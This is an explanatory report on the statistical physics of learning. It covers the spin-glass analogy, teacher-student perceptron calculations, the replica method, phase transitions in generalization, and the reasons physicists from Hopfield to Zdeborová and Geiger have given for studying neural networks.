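# Why study learning with statistical physics? The reasons researchers give in reviews, lecture notes and essays

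## What is the statistical physics of learning, and where do its researchers state their reasons?

The statistical physics of learning applies the methods physicists use for systems of many interacting parts to learning machines, chiefly artificial neural networks. A neural network is a program with many adjustable numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them until the program gives the right outputs for a set of examples. The field took shape in the 1980s, after physicists saw that the equations for simple networks matched those for spin glasses, magnetic materials whose atoms interact with random and conflicting strengths. Its main subject has been generalization, or how well a trained network does on data outside its training set.

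Most of the results concern models far simpler than a commercial chatbot, so a newcomer may wonder what the work is for. Physicists have given their reasons in review articles, textbooks, lecture notes and essays. It is hard to tell whether those reasons include the dangers of AI, partly because the texts are technical and partly because they usually don't use "control" and "alignment" in the AI safety sense.

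### How a learning problem becomes a physics problem

The physics starts from the standard model of a magnet, in which each atom carries a spin that points up (+1) or down (−1). Each pair of neighboring spins i and j contributes an energy −J_ij s_i s_j, so a positive coupling J_ij favors spins that point the same way. In an ordinary magnet, every coupling has the same positive value. In a spin glass, the couplings are random, some positive and some negative, and in general no arrangement of the spins satisfies them all. Physicists call this disorder "quenched", or frozen-in, because the couplings stay fixed while the spins change.

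Mézard (2023), in *Spin glass theory and its new challenge*, carries this picture over to networks. The weights W take the place of the spins. The loss L(W), a number that measures the network's errors on its training examples, takes the place of the energy. The weights interact because the loss depends on all of them jointly, so that a change in one shifts the best values of the others. The training examples correspond to the random couplings: they fix the shape of the energy and do not move while the weights do. Every possible setting of the weights then has a probability,

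P(W) = P₀(W) exp(−βL(W)) / Z,

where P₀ expresses which weights are plausible before training, β is an inverse temperature, and Z (the "partition function") is the total over all settings that makes the probabilities sum to one. At large β nearly all the probability sits on the weights with the lowest loss, and training becomes a search for the lowest-energy state of a disordered material.

An older version of the analogy is reversed, which can confuse readers who meet both. In the memory network that John Hopfield proposed in 1982, the neurons are the spins and the weights are the couplings. Later in the decade, Elizabeth Gardner instead treated the weights as the quantities that vary, and most work on learning has followed her.

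Mézard explains that a theory of random materials can describe one particular material because of self-averaging. Two lumps of copper containing 1 percent manganese have quite different couplings, atom by atom, yet they give the same magnetic measurements, because in a large sample these measurements hardly depend on the individual couplings. If the same holds for networks, a theorist can assume a probability distribution for the data and calculate what happens for almost every dataset drawn from it. This is a typical-case result, whereas classical statistical learning theory mostly supplies worst-case results, which hold for every dataset, however unfavorable.

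The correspondence has limits. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, give a full dictionary of corresponding terms, in which the noise of the training algorithm corresponds to temperature. But they caution that the loss is not strictly a physical energy, because it depends on the data and may change with the training procedure. The noise is also uneven, so a real network may not settle into the distribution written above.

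### The teacher-student perceptron

Lenka Zdeborová of EPFL, the technical university in Lausanne, wrote in the abstract of a talk, *Understanding machine learning via solvable models*, that "theoretical physics often proceeds in terms of solvable synthetic models." A solvable model is a simplified learning problem whose behavior one can calculate exactly when it is very large. The best-known one contains two perceptrons. A perceptron, the simplest neural network, takes a list x of N numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products and outputs +1 or −1 according to the sign of the sum.

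One perceptron, the teacher, has a fixed weight vector T. Random inputs arrive, each component drawn from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and the teacher labels them. The other perceptron, the student, sees the inputs and the labels but not T, and has to find a weight vector S that reproduces the labels. The whole comparison between the two comes down to one number, their normalized overlap

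R = S·T / (|S| |T|),

which is the cosine of the angle θ between the vectors. R is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are perpendicular.

Ariosto (2025), in *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Insubria in Como, derives the student's error with a geometrical argument. Project an input onto the plane that contains S and T. The teacher's answer depends only on which side of the line perpendicular to T the projection falls, and the student's only on the line perpendicular to S. The two lines cross at the angle θ, and teacher and student disagree in the two opposite wedges between them. Gaussian inputs have no preferred direction, so the chance of landing in a wedge is 2θ out of 2π, and the average error on new inputs is

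ε = θ/π = arccos(R)/π.

A student that has learned nothing (R = 0) is wrong on half of inputs, one with R = 0.5 on a third, and one with R = 0.9 still on about 14 percent. The formula does not depend on how the student learned, but the learning method does affect how fast R approaches 1, as *Theory of Interacting Neural Networks* notes for students that see their examples one at a time. Researchers still use the formula. *Generalization properties of the token perceptron* (2026) derives a version for networks whose outputs are vectors, which reduces to arccos(R)/π when each output is a single number.

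But ε is an average. As long as R is below 1, the student is wrong on every input inside the wedges, so even a student with a small ε can get every answer wrong if the inputs all come from there.

### What the replica method computes

The harder part is to find R for a given amount of data. Let P be the number of examples and α = P/N the number per weight. Ariosto first tries a short cut. A student with error ε agrees with the teacher on all P examples with probability (1 − ε)^P. Against this, there are vastly more students nearly perpendicular to the teacher than close to it, in a proportion that grows like sin(πε) to the power N. Multiply the two, and for large N almost all the students that fit the data should have the ε that maximizes

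ln sin(πε) + α ln(1 − ε).

With no data this gives ε = 1/2, and with plenty of data roughly ε = 1/α, but the result disagrees with experiment. The shortcut averages the number of successful students over all datasets, which in effect lets the examples and the student adapt to each other, whereas a real student learns from fixed examples. The correct method averages the logarithm of Z, so that a few rare datasets with very large numbers of successful students cannot dominate the average.

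Averages of logarithms are hard to compute, so the replica method starts with averages of whole-number powers of Z. These are easier because Zⁿ is the partition function of n copies, or replicas, of the same student facing the same data. The method computes the average for n copies, assumes how similar the copies are to one another, and then continues the formula down to n = 0 to recover the average of the logarithm. The result describes a typical student after training on a typical dataset. For the perceptron, it is a curve of R, and so of error, against α.

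Such curves can change abruptly, as water does when it freezes. Mézard reports that when the weights can only be +1 or −1, the student's error drops abruptly to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight. In the related storage problem, the labels are random and there is no teacher. Gabrié, Ganguli and colleagues (2023) recount in *Neural networks* the classic result that a perceptron with N continuous weights can typically fit at most 2N such examples.

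The step to n = 0 is not a proof, but mathematicians have since established the replica result rigorously for the perceptron when the student knows the statistical rules used to generate the teacher. Gabrié and colleagues wrote in 2023 that replica calculations apparently fell short for general deep networks. But in 2026 five researchers led by Jean Barbier at ICTP, the international physics center in Trieste, published a theory of optimal learning in a class of deep networks with about as many parameters as training data. Barbier told Foffano in *How AI Learns* that the community had been stuck on this problem for decades.

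### The groups and the kinds of text

Paris has centers of this work at the École Normale Supérieure and in the groups of the PRAIRIE institute. Zdeborová and Florent Krzakala each lead a laboratory at EPFL in Lausanne. Giorgio Parisi, who solved the main spin-glass model, trained many of the field's researchers at Sapienza University of Rome. One of them, Carlo Lucibello, is now at Bocconi University in Milan with Mézard and Riccardo Zecchina. Trieste has Barbier's group and Sebastian Goldt's, which is at the graduate school SISSA. Goldt spent three years in Paris with Krzakala and Zdeborová.

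These people and their colleagues elsewhere write several kinds of text, and the kind affects which reasons appear. In a review, researchers have to tell a physics journal's readers why the subject deserves a survey now. Huang and Deng, who work in Japan and China, open theirs in the usual way, by saying that the success of deep learning has outpaced its theory and that statistical physics has suitable concepts. They then spend longer on how their review differs from earlier ones, such as *Statistical Mechanics of Deep Learning* (Bahri, Kadmon and colleagues, 2020), than on why anyone needs the theory. The reasons in a review often take up only a sentence or two near the top, and they tend to concern a gap in knowledge, which researchers can claim to fill with a review.

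In a textbook's preface, an author can make the case for a whole field to readers who don't yet work in it, but textbooks become dated. *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, by Andreas Engel and Christian Van den Broeck, is still the reference for the perceptron calculations. It came out in 2001, and its case for the subject belongs with those made in the 1990s reviews.

Lecture notes are the poorest source of reasons, since the students are already attending and lecturers rarely justify the course to them. Krzakala and Zdeborová (2024), in *Statistical Physics Methods in Optimization and Machine Learning*, say that they want to give the background for entering the field, and warn that the focus will be "more theoretical than practical". The introduction to Loureiro (2024), *Four lectures on Statistical Physics of Learning*, is the single word "Slides." Loureiro, of the École Normale Supérieure,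 motivated the subject aloud, so the lack of reasons in the printed notes doesn't mean he had none. Hohm (2026), in *Lecture Notes on Statistical Physics and Neural Networks*, says he taught the material in Berlin because the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics had gone to work on neural networks, because techniques from quantum field theory might prove useful for them, and "most importantly" because he wanted to learn the details himself. Announcements of summer schools also give few reasons. The announcement for the Les Houches School of Physics' *Summer school on Statistical Physics of Machine learning* (2022) listed an intended audience and twelve topics, but gave no argument for the research.

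Researchers make their case most openly in short essays. Zdeborová (2020) states the claim in the title *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists*. In lecture slides a year earlier, Zdeborová (2019) had raised the obvious objection: "Isn't engineering enough, simply because 'it works'?" Essayists write for people who may disagree, so they have to explain what would be lost without the work. Essays therefore give the most reasons per page, but they are also strongly shaped by the wish to persuade. News items from research institutes call for even more caution because their writers look for uses. Foffano's article for ICTP mentions cheaper and less energy-hungry training of AI models, a benefit that readers can understand without knowing technical terms such as "replica".

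### Classes of reason, and what counts as one

Seven classes cover the reasons that matter here.

| Class | What the authors say the research is for |
|---|---|
| Explaining generalization | Accounting for why trained networks do well on new data, or why deep learning works at all |
| Curiosity | Understanding for its own sake, with no use in view |
| Reliability | Knowing when to trust a system's outputs and how large its errors may be |
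| Interpretability | Explaining in human terms why a network produced an output |
| Better engineering | Faster, cheaper or more accurate AI |
| Benefit to physics or neuroscience | New methods and problems for physics, or insight into the brain |
| Risk, control or alignment | Preventing serious harm from misuse, accident or loss of control; keeping AI under human direction; making AI pursue what its designers and users intend |

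A passage counts as a stated reason when its authors say why people should do the research, not what the research found or what a course will teach. Hohm's three motives do not count because they explain a set of lecture notes. Rudy Skerk, one of Barbier's co-authors, said that their next step "could help train real AI models faster and at lower cost". This counts as Skerk's reason, under engineering, even though it appears in a news item. A passage may fall into several classes.

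This report classifies reasons by their meaning rather than their vocabulary. Huang and Deng write of "control parameters", the quantities one adjusts to move a system between phases, and Loureiro of the "alignment between spins". Neither phrase has anything to do with AI safety. Mézard hopes for a theory that would make a network's predictions into statements "whose worst-case behaviour can be controlled". That is a reason, but it belongs under reliability because by control he means limiting errors.

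Ariosto's thesis is harder to classify under this rule. In the opening pages he says that handing decisions to neural networks raises ethical problems, but he places these outside the scope of the thesis, so they are not a reason for the work. A few lines later he asks whether readers would trust an algorithm to drive their car without knowing how it works. He imagines a crash after the system mistakes a patch of asphalt for another car, and says that a deep understanding of such algorithms can reduce the risk. This is a reason for the work, and mainly one of reliability. It also counts under risk, because a car crash is serious accidental harm and Ariosto offers the research as a remedy. The example is narrow, since it involves one faulty system and doesn't mention misuse or AI escaping human direction. Anyone who uses "AI risk" only for those larger dangers would exclude it.

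## What reasons did the field give before deep learning?

Deep neural networks, which have many layers of artificial neurons between input and output, began to win pattern-recognition competitions around 2010. By then physicists had been studying learning for about 25 years. In their older reviews and textbooks, they justified this work by appealing to the brain, the interest of the physics and the shortcomings of the learning theory that computer scientists used. Later they added a more practical aim, to find out how much data a task needs and when an algorithm can solve it. Before deep learning, they could not argue, as their successors do, that a hugely successful technology lacked an explanation.

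### Models of memory and the brain

The oldest reason concerns the brain, because the field began with memory. Hopfield's 1982 network was what Gabrié and colleagues call a "toy biological model" of associative memory. Each memory is a pattern of active and silent neurons, and a network that starts from a damaged version of the pattern usually recovers the original. Hopfield estimated that N neurons could hold about 0.14N random patterns, or 140 patterns for 1,000 neurons. Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky then used the replica method to work out how recall fails. When the network holds too many patterns, the memories become unstable and the neurons freeze into a spin-glass state.

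In a 1988 Physics Today article, Sompolinsky conceded that such models were "gross oversimplifications of biology". He defended them by arguing that theorists could study them systematically, and so might learn how computation in living things differs from computation in digital machines. He added that psychologists used the models to think about cognition. He also argued that, apart from any link to the brain, large and strongly coupled systems out of equilibrium were "a challenging problem in its own right" for theoretical physicists.

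Some physicists still put biology first in the 1990s. Horner and Kühn (1996), in *Neural Networks*, reviewed about ten years of work by physicists and chose to emphasize biological relevance over the questions that matter to statistics and machine learning. They opened with the challenge of understanding at least part of how our brain works.

Engel and Van den Broeck, in *Statistical Mechanics of Learning*, accept the obvious objection that artificial neurons are far too crude to represent real ones, and write that for every objection to the standard model neuron one can easily find another. They reply that in magnets, liquid crystals and superfluids, the behavior of the whole often depends surprisingly little on the details of the parts. Their "central hypothesis" is that learning from examples is a collective property of this kind, which one can study in large networks of very simple units.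 This analogy is a good reason to try simple models, but it doesn't establish that the brain resembles a magnet in the relevant way. The book is mainly about how to calculate a network's error from the number of examples it has seen, and that calculation hardly depends on how the brain works.

### Learning as a new problem for physics

Engel and Van den Broeck call the perceptron the "hydrogen atom" of the field. Hydrogen is the only neutral atom simple enough for an exact quantum-mechanical solution, and physicists learned from it how to think about the others. The comparison gave researchers a reason to study the perceptron even if it wasn't a good machine. This mattered because the perceptron's reputation had collapsed in 1969, when critics clearly stated its limitations after several years of inflated hopes.

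In a 1993 survey for Reviews of Modern Physics, Michael Biehl and two co-authors went further and described learning a rule as closely related to other inverse problems in physics, in which one works back from observations to whatever produced them. They also pointed out that physicists had developed new exact methods by working on learning. On this view, studying learning benefits physics and would be worthwhile even if engineers never used the results.

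In *Statistical mechanics of learning from examples*, Seung, Sompolinsky and Tishby (1992) evidently saw no need to explain why their problem was worth solving. Their abstract starts with the set-up, in which training with random noise leads to a distribution of networks at a temperature T. They distinguish rules that the student network can reproduce perfectly from rules that it can't, and compare approximate theories with the exact treatment. They name no application, but readers of a physics journal would have recognized the kind of problem at once.

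Another reason was surprise that learning works. Engel and Van den Broeck begin with a perceptron that has to decide which of two ten-digit binary numbers is larger. About a million inputs are possible, yet after a few hundred random examples the network makes few mistakes. It first learns the weights for the leading digits, which decide most comparisons. The first three digits of the two numbers agree only one time in eight, and a guess is then right half the time, so a network that has learned only those digits answers 15 out of 16 cases correctly. Engel and Van den Broeck's more general explanation, which came into question fifteen years later, is that a perceptron can carry out only a very limited set of rules, so it is comparatively easy to pick out the right one from examples.

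### The jump to perfect generalization

The strongest claim physicists made to people outside physics was that they could predict learning curves, meaning the error as a function of the number of examples, more precisely than existing theory could. Their best example was the perceptron with weights of +1 or −1, whose error drops abruptly to zero at about 1.25 examples per weight. A network with 1,000 weights therefore needs only about 1,250 examples to completely determine the teacher network that labeled them, although there are 2^1000 possible inputs when each component is also +1 or −1.

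The jump depends on the weights being discrete. A student with continuous weights can always move a little closer to the teacher. Sompolinsky, Tishby and Seung (1990), in *Learning from examples in large neural networks*, found that when the training error varies smoothly with such weights, the error on new inputs eventually shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of examples. Weights of ±1 leave a gap around the teacher. The closest wrong student differs from it in a single weight, which makes their overlap R = 1 − 2/N. Put this into the formula ε = arccos(R)/π and the student's error comes out at about

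ε ≈ 2/(π√N).

For N = 10,000 that is 0.64 percent. At 1.25 examples per weight there are 12,500 examples, so this near-perfect student gets about 80 of them wrong on average, and its chance of fitting them all is roughly e^−80. Students farther from the teacher make more mistakes, but there are far more of them, so some may fit every example by chance when examples are few. Above the threshold, only the teacher fits every example in a typical dataset.

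The physicists had calculated the jump to perfect generalization with the replica method but had not proved it. Proofs soon followed. Baum and Lyuu (1991), in *The Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, credited the physics papers and proved that the jump happens by 2.0821 examples per weight. Lyuu and Rivin (1992), in *Tight Bounds on Transition to Perfect Generalization in Perceptrons*, lowered this bound to about 1.448. Above that value, the expected number of wrong students that fit the data shrinks toward zero, and below it, the expected number grows exponentially with N.

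The remaining gap between 1.25 and 1.448 arises because Lyuu and Rivin used the average number of surviving wrong students, which a few unusual datasets can inflate, as they do in the shortcut calculation for continuous weights. Between these two values, the average is huge even though a typical dataset leaves no wrong students.

To see why the result impressed people, compare it with a simple guarantee that holds for any distribution of inputs. There are 2^N possible students. One with error ε fits αN examples with probability (1 − ε)^(αN), so the expected number of bad students that survive becomes small only when

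ε > 1 − 2^(−1/α).

At α = 1.25 this guarantee still permits an error of 43 percent, where the typical error is zero.

Some computer scientists agreed, including David Haussler and Michael Kearns, who wrote *Rigorous Learning Curve Bounds from Statistical Mechanics* in the 1990s with two of the physicists, Seung and Tishby. The standard theory at the time relied on the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the largest number of inputs that a class of networks can label in every possible way. Haussler and colleagues thought that perhaps the most striking evidence that VC bounds can miss the true shape of a learning curve came from statistical physics. They then used ideas from physics to prove bounds that are often considerably tighter and can reproduce sudden jumps in the curve.

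The worst-case bounds still hold. They cover every distribution of inputs, whereas the jump requires random inputs, a very large network and a teacher whose rule the student can match exactly. Training can also fail even when there are enough examples to identify the teacher. Sompolinsky and his co-authors found that, for a range of dataset sizes, the perfect solution coexists with a metastable spin-glass state, in which a training algorithm can get stuck.

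### When inference is possible, and when it is easy

This difference between having enough data and being able to use it became a separate reason to study learning with statistical physics. For the ±1 perceptron, Mézard reports that message-passing algorithms, which repeatedly update the estimate of each weight based on the others, can find the teacher once there are more than about 1.5 examples per weight. Between 1.25 and 1.5, the data determine the answer, but these algorithms don't find it.

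Zdeborová and Krzakala built their 2016 review around such thresholds. Deep learning was already famous, but they chose the wider subject of inferring hidden quantities from partial or noisy observations. They wanted to know when the observations contain enough information to recover those quantities, and which algorithms can do so efficiently. Their two main applications were compressed sensing, which recovers a signal from a small number of measurements, and community detection, which finds groups in a network from its links alone.

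Community detection gives a particularly clean threshold. Suppose that a large network contains two hidden groups of equal size, and that each member has on average a links within its own group and b links to the other, placed at random. One can detect the groups better than by guessing only if

(a − b)² > a + b.

With nine links per member, the groups can be detected only if more than six of those links, on average, stay inside the group. Below that threshold, even an ideal algorithm with unlimited time can't do better than chance. With more groups, there can also be a range where detection is possible but no known efficient algorithm achieves it. Aurélien Decelle, Krzakala, Cristopher Moore and Zdeborová worked this out in 2011 with spin-glass methods, and their results led to a new kind of algorithm for sparse networks.

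This is more useful to an engineer than the earlier reasons because it shows how far an existing method falls short of the best possible one. The change had begun before 2016. John Hertz noted in Physics Today's review of *Statistical Mechanics of Learning* that Engel and Van den Broeck sketched applications to error-correcting codes and hard optimization problems in their final chapter.

### The history as physicists told it in 2019

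Deep learning had changed the apparent purpose of the older work by the time Carleo, Cirac and colleagues surveyed the links between the two fields in *Machine learning and the physical sciences* (2019). Two of the eight authors had contributed to the history they described. Tishby had co-written the 1990 and 1992 papers on learning from examples, and Zdeborová had co-written the 2016 review.

They begin their history in the mid-1980s, when learning from examples was replacing AI based on logic and rules. They name two founding papers: Hopfield's, which modeled biological memory, and Leslie Valiant's 1984 theory of the learnable, which began the worst-case tradition. They explicitly leave out the large body of physics work on recurrent networks, whose outputs feed back into them, with biological applications. After Hopfield, they discuss Elizabeth Gardner's calculations, and then learning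 curves with much richer behavior than the worst-case bounds had suggested.

They acknowledge that the field peaked in the early 1990s but had "rather minor influence" on machine-learning practitioners and theorists, who wanted bounds that didn't depend on the distribution of inputs. Hertz had earlier told physicists that their methods had made a significant impact on learning theory. The later assessment is easier to believe because it is less flattering to the people who made it, although it also fits a story in which a neglected field proves right. Carleo and colleagues attribute the neglect of one branch of the work, finding simple structure in large tables of data, partly to physicists' own lack of mathematical rigor and poor grasp of which problems algorithms could solve.

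In 2016 Chiyuan Zhang and colleagues showed that standard image-classification networks can fit completely random labels perfectly. Yet the same networks do well on new images when trained on the true labels. Worst-case bounds that depend only on what a network can fit give no useful guarantee for such networks, which made the old complaint about these bounds urgent. Engel and Van den Broeck had explained the perceptron's success by the small number of rules it can carry out, but that explanation doesn't apply to networks that can fit random labels.

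Carleo and colleagues compared the situation to physics just before quantum mechanics, when experiments kept producing results that no theory could explain. They thought it was the "perfect time" to revive the physicists' approach. But the failure of one theory doesn't show that another will succeed, and they acknowledged that physicists still had to replace independent random inputs with realistic data and extend their methods to networks with many wide layers. They also expected the worst-case and typical-case approaches to complement each other, and hoped the two would eventually meet.

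### Which reasons lasted

Understanding the brain faded most as a reason for studying learning. Gabrié and colleagues still begin with Hopfield, but they want to explain the efficiency of modern deep learning. When they update his model, they connect it to the transformer, the network design behind large language models. In *The Statistical Physics of Learning Revisited*, Biehl attributes the new momentum of the statistical physics approach to revived interest in neural networks and deep learning.

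The argument that learning is interesting as physics has lasted better. Mézard argues that spin-glass theory needs a new chapter to deal with real data, which are correlated and have parts made up of smaller parts. This is close to what Biehl and his co-authors argued in 1993. He also repeats the complaint that worst-case bounds are far from what experiments typically show. But he treats the famous jump, once the field's advertisement, as one of several benchmarks from early work on perceptrons, and he stresses that deep networks behave very differently. Ordinary training finds good weights in them with little sign of the rough landscape of a spin glass, and adding more weights often reduces the error on new data when one would expect it to rise.

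Researchers still cite thresholds and algorithms as a reason, though the motivation is now more commercial. Gabrié and colleagues hope to scale message passing up to deep networks, partly because it could train networks with discrete weights, such as the ±1 weights behind physicists' most striking result in 1990. These networks need less computation and energy.

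## Why should physicists be the ones to explain deep learning?

In 2020 Zdeborová, then at the Institute of Theoretical Physics near Paris, published a short comment in Nature Physics called *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists*. She argued that progress in explaining why deep learning works needs "precisely the physicists' perspective and approach". She was answering an objection she had raised herself, that statisticians, mathematicians and computer scientists were already working on the problem and a physicist could reasonably wait for their answers and then use them. The American theorist Daniel Roberts made a similar appeal a year later. Most reviews argue only that the subject deserves study, while Zdeborová also argues about who should study it, which is harder to establish.

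### Three questions from 1995

Zdeborová starts from three questions that the statistician Leo Breiman listed in 1995. Why don't networks with very many weights overfit (memorize the training examples and then fail on new ones)? How many parameters do they effectively have? And why doesn't gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, get stuck at weights that fit the training data but do badly on other data? She wrote that 25 years later all three questions were still open and still occupied most learning theorists.

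Breiman is an odd ally for a theorist, since he thought mathematical theory was not critical to the development of machine learning. Zdeborová's account of the history partly supports him, because she attributes the engineering progress of the previous two decades mostly to larger datasets and faster computers, and little of it to better networks or training algorithms.

She then explains why a theory is so hard to build. It must account for the network's architecture (the number, width and type of its layers), the training algorithm and the structure of the data, because what a network learns depends on all three. A theory of shallow networks isn't enough, since deep networks clearly outperform them in practice. Good weights are useful only if a fast algorithm can find them. Computer scientists showed in the 1980s that training even a simple network can be computationally prohibitive on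 the worst possible dataset, so photographs of cats and dogs must have some property that makes learning feasible. The three ingredients also depend on one another, because engineers choose an architecture that can represent the structure in their data in a form the algorithm can learn.

She acknowledges that the older physics also falls short by this standard. It used random inputs and shallow networks, and it did not solve the gradient-based training that engineers use. Her case for physicists therefore rests on how they work rather than on what they had already explained.

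### Between proof and product

Carleo and colleagues, Zdeborová among them, had already compared deep learning to physics just before quantum mechanics. In the 2020 comment, she uses the comparison to explain what deep learning research lacked. Learning theorists demanded very high mathematical rigor, while engineers wanted to lower the test error, the error on data held back from training. She asks physicists to imagine a problem in their own field studied only by mathematical physicists who insist on full proofs and industrial colleagues who have to deliver a product. Quantum mechanics also needed experimenters who simply wanted to understand nature, and theorists who explained the experiments with principled arguments that fell short of proof.

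She thinks physicists can fill this gap because they are used to designing careful experiments that reveal unexpected but reproducible behavior, and to explaining that behavior with models that leave out almost all the detail. Her example is the Ising model, the standard spin model of a magnet. It leaves out the quantum mechanics behind magnetic forces and the details of any particular material, yet it explains why a magnet loses its magnetism when it gets hot enough.

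The comment also lists practical worries. People often describe deep networks as black boxes that are hard to interpret and give satisfactory answers in some cases but not others, without anyone knowing quite when. Researchers who apply them to physics wonder how to build in known symmetries and constraints, and how to interpret the results scientifically. They also need to quantify errors when the training and test data come from different sources, as when a network trained on simulated particle collisions has to classify real ones.

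These are mostly the worries of scientists who use a powerful tool without knowing how reliable it is. They belong under reliability and interpretability, like Mézard's hope of controlling worst-case behavior. Zdeborová doesn't mention any dangers from AI, such as misuse, accidents or loss of control. She ends by appealing to curiosity rather than returning to the practical worries, and asks physicists to study deep networks "with the same unceasing desire that drives our quest to understand" the world.

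### Is it enough that it works?

A reader who doesn't share that curiosity may ask why anyone needs an explanation. Zdeborová (2019) takes up this question in *What has statistical physics to say about machine learning?*, a set of slides for lectures in Paris. She describes engineering as setting an objective, such as the best accuracy on a standard collection of photographs, and building a tool that reaches it. Science requires understanding why the tool works, and she thought the science of deep learning was in its infancy. She then asks whether engineering is enough because "it works", and answers with Breiman's list, remarking that nobody has answered it. This shows that understanding is missing, but doesn't explain what an engineer would lose by doing without it.

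Benjamin Aubin (2020), in *Mean-field methods and algorithmic perspectives for high-dimensional machine learning*, has a better answer for engineers. He points out that a baby can learn to recognize dogs and cats from a few pictures, whereas the best models of the time needed millions. Training oversized networks on huge datasets may therefore be a wasteful way to learn, and nobody can tell how wasteful without a theory of what is possible.

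Gabrié and colleagues also discuss efficiency, but they mainly want to know why present methods work so well. Their two goals are to explain why training tends to find weights that work on new data, when a large network has many other settings that fit the training data equally well, and to understand the advantage of depth. They also suggest why methods from natural science might suit a man-made object. So many laboratories keep changing neural networks that the networks have come to resemble "complex, highly evolved natural systems", and knowing how engineers built a network does not explain its behavior.

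### Two models put to the test

Zdeborová's slides give a better picture than her general argument of what the physicists' way of working can achieve. One example concerns Breiman's question about bad minima, poor settings of the weights that no small change can improve. A popular explanation was that such minima disappear when the signal in the data is strong enough, so gradient descent has nowhere to get stuck.

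She and her colleagues tested this on a problem they could solve. A vector of N numbers is hidden, and the algorithm is given only noisy products of pairs and triples of its entries. They counted the bad minima at each noise level and separately calculated where gradient descent goes when its steps are very small. Gradient descent found the hidden vector even at noise levels where bad minima remained. From a random start, it first descends to a particular level of loss. The minima at that level turn into slopes toward the hidden vector while other bad minima remain elsewhere, and the algorithm never reaches those.

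This toy problem contains no neural network, and the formula for the noise level at which gradient descent starts to succeed was a conjecture. But one counterexample is enough to show that bad minima need not trap gradient descent. It doesn't show that gradient descent escapes them in the same way in real networks, and Zdeborová asks on her slide whether the result applies beyond this model.

In the other example, physicists corrected a model that failed. In the usual teacher-student model with a layer of hidden neurons between input and output, the student's error stops falling for a while, until its hidden neurons specialize and each matches a different one of the teacher's. Zdeborová and her co-authors found no such plateau in networks that learned to tell odd from even digits in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten numerals. They also found that two students trained independently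 on the teacher's random inputs learned the same function, while two trained on MNIST learned different ones.

They therefore changed the data. In their "hidden manifold" model, each input x starts as a short list c of d hidden numbers, which a fixed random matrix F expands into a much longer list:

x = f(cF),

where f is a simple nonlinear function applied to each entry. The teacher labels the input by looking at c and never sees x. With d = 10, the plateau vanished and independent students learned different functions, as they had on MNIST. Both changes were necessary: the inputs had to come from a few hidden numbers, and the labels had to depend on those numbers. Solving the model mathematically was still on the to-do list in 2019, but Gabrié and colleagues report that theorists later did so and found that generalization depends on d.

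The new model matches only two features of one easy task, and a different model might match them as well. Still, the mismatch is relevant to one of Zdeborová's practical worries. Handwritten digits fill a tiny part of the space of possible inputs, so training on them provides little information about how a network should behave on other inputs. Two networks can give the same outputs on familiar data but different outputs on data from another source.

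### Why learning from images ought to fail

Geiger, Petrini and Wyart (2020), in *A Phase Diagram for Deep Learning*, give the sharpest statement of what needs explaining. They are physicists at EPFL, and their central puzzle is the curse of dimensionality. If data points can vary in d independent directions, the typical distance from one point to its nearest neighbor among P examples shrinks only as

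δ ~ P^(−1/d).

Halving that distance takes 2^d times as many examples. Even after allowing for correlations between pixels, they put d at about 14 for MNIST and 30 for CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs. A method that classifies each image by its nearest known example would therefore need about 16,000 times as much data to halve the distance for MNIST, and about a billion times as much for CIFAR-10. In practice, the test error of good image classifiers falls as P^(−β), with β between 0.3 and 0.5, so four to ten times as much data is enough to halve the error. Deep networks must be using some structure in images that isn't captured by the distances between them.

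Zdeborová had called Breiman's questions open, but Geiger and colleagues thought that recent work had made substantial progress on two of them. They address the question of bad minima by comparing a network to a box of grains. Loosely packed grains can move until none overlap. Above a critical density they jam, and the remaining overlaps raise the energy. In a network, each training example is a constraint, and each weight adds some freedom to satisfy the constraints. Training jams at a loss above zero if the network has too few weights. With enough weights, the loss reaches zero, and the surrounding landscape has many flat directions.

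The puzzle about overfitting is that test error peaks when a network has just enough weights to fit its data, then falls as the network grows further. Geiger and colleagues attribute the fall to a decrease in the noise caused by the random starting weights. The noise in the network's output shrinks with the number of weights N as N^(−1/4), and the extra error it causes shrinks as the square of that, N^(−1/2). If this is right, averaging the outputs of several networks with different starting weights should have much the same effect as making one network bigger. When they averaged 20 networks, the peak disappeared. This is what Zdeborová meant by a refined experiment, and engineers can use the result by training several medium-sized networks and averaging their outputs.

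The curse of dimensionality remained unexplained for them in 2020, but they describe a simple model of how a network might beat it. Suppose that the label depends on only one of d input directions. In "lazy" training the weights barely move, and the network fits the data with whatever features it had at the start. In "feature learning" the weights change substantially. They grow along the direction that matters, so the network becomes less sensitive to all the others. Calculation then gives different exponents for the two kinds of training:

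β_lazy = d/(3d − 2), and β_feature = (3d − 1)/(6d − 4).

For large d these exponents come to 1/3 and 1/2, so halving the error takes eight times as much data with lazy training but only four times as much with feature learning. Geiger and colleagues had measured roughly the same two exponents in convolutional networks, the type usually used for images.

The agreement is impressive for such a crude model, although some of it may be luck. In most of their tests with fully connected networks, which have no built-in assumptions about images, lazy training did better than feature learning. The model therefore explains how feature learning can help, but not when it will. They call for additional simple models of data, with subtler regularities for a network to learn.

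### Are the models too simple?

After three years of solving such models, Aubin conceded that they were still far from realistic enough for engineers to use directly in deciding a network's size and architecture, how to train it or how much data it needs. He defended the approach by arguing that physicists use simple networks and synthetic data to find universal properties, which may also hold in realistic cases.

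His work on the committee machine, a network whose K hidden neurons vote on the answer, is an example. With N inputs and many hidden neurons, Zdeborová's slides give about 7.65KN as the number of examples that contain enough information to learn the teacher's rule well. The best algorithm they had needed a number proportional to K²N, so doubling the hidden neurons doubles the data needed in principle but quadruples the data the algorithm needs. Engineers can't use the figure 7.65 for a real network, but the gap between having enough data and being able to use it doesn't obviously depend on the details of the model. The same kind of gap appears in the ±1 perceptron and in community detection.

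The defense is strongest when a mechanism found in a toy model also appears in realistic networks. Gabrié and colleagues describe student networks with more hidden neurons than their teacher. If the final layer of weights is fixed, the extra neurons add noise and the student gets worse. If training can adjust that layer, several student neurons copy each teacher neuron, the network averages out their errors, and the extra neurons help. Averaging also explained why larger networks did better in the experiments of Geiger and colleagues on real images. The two cases are not identical, but a theorist who had studied only the toy model would have known to look for averaging.

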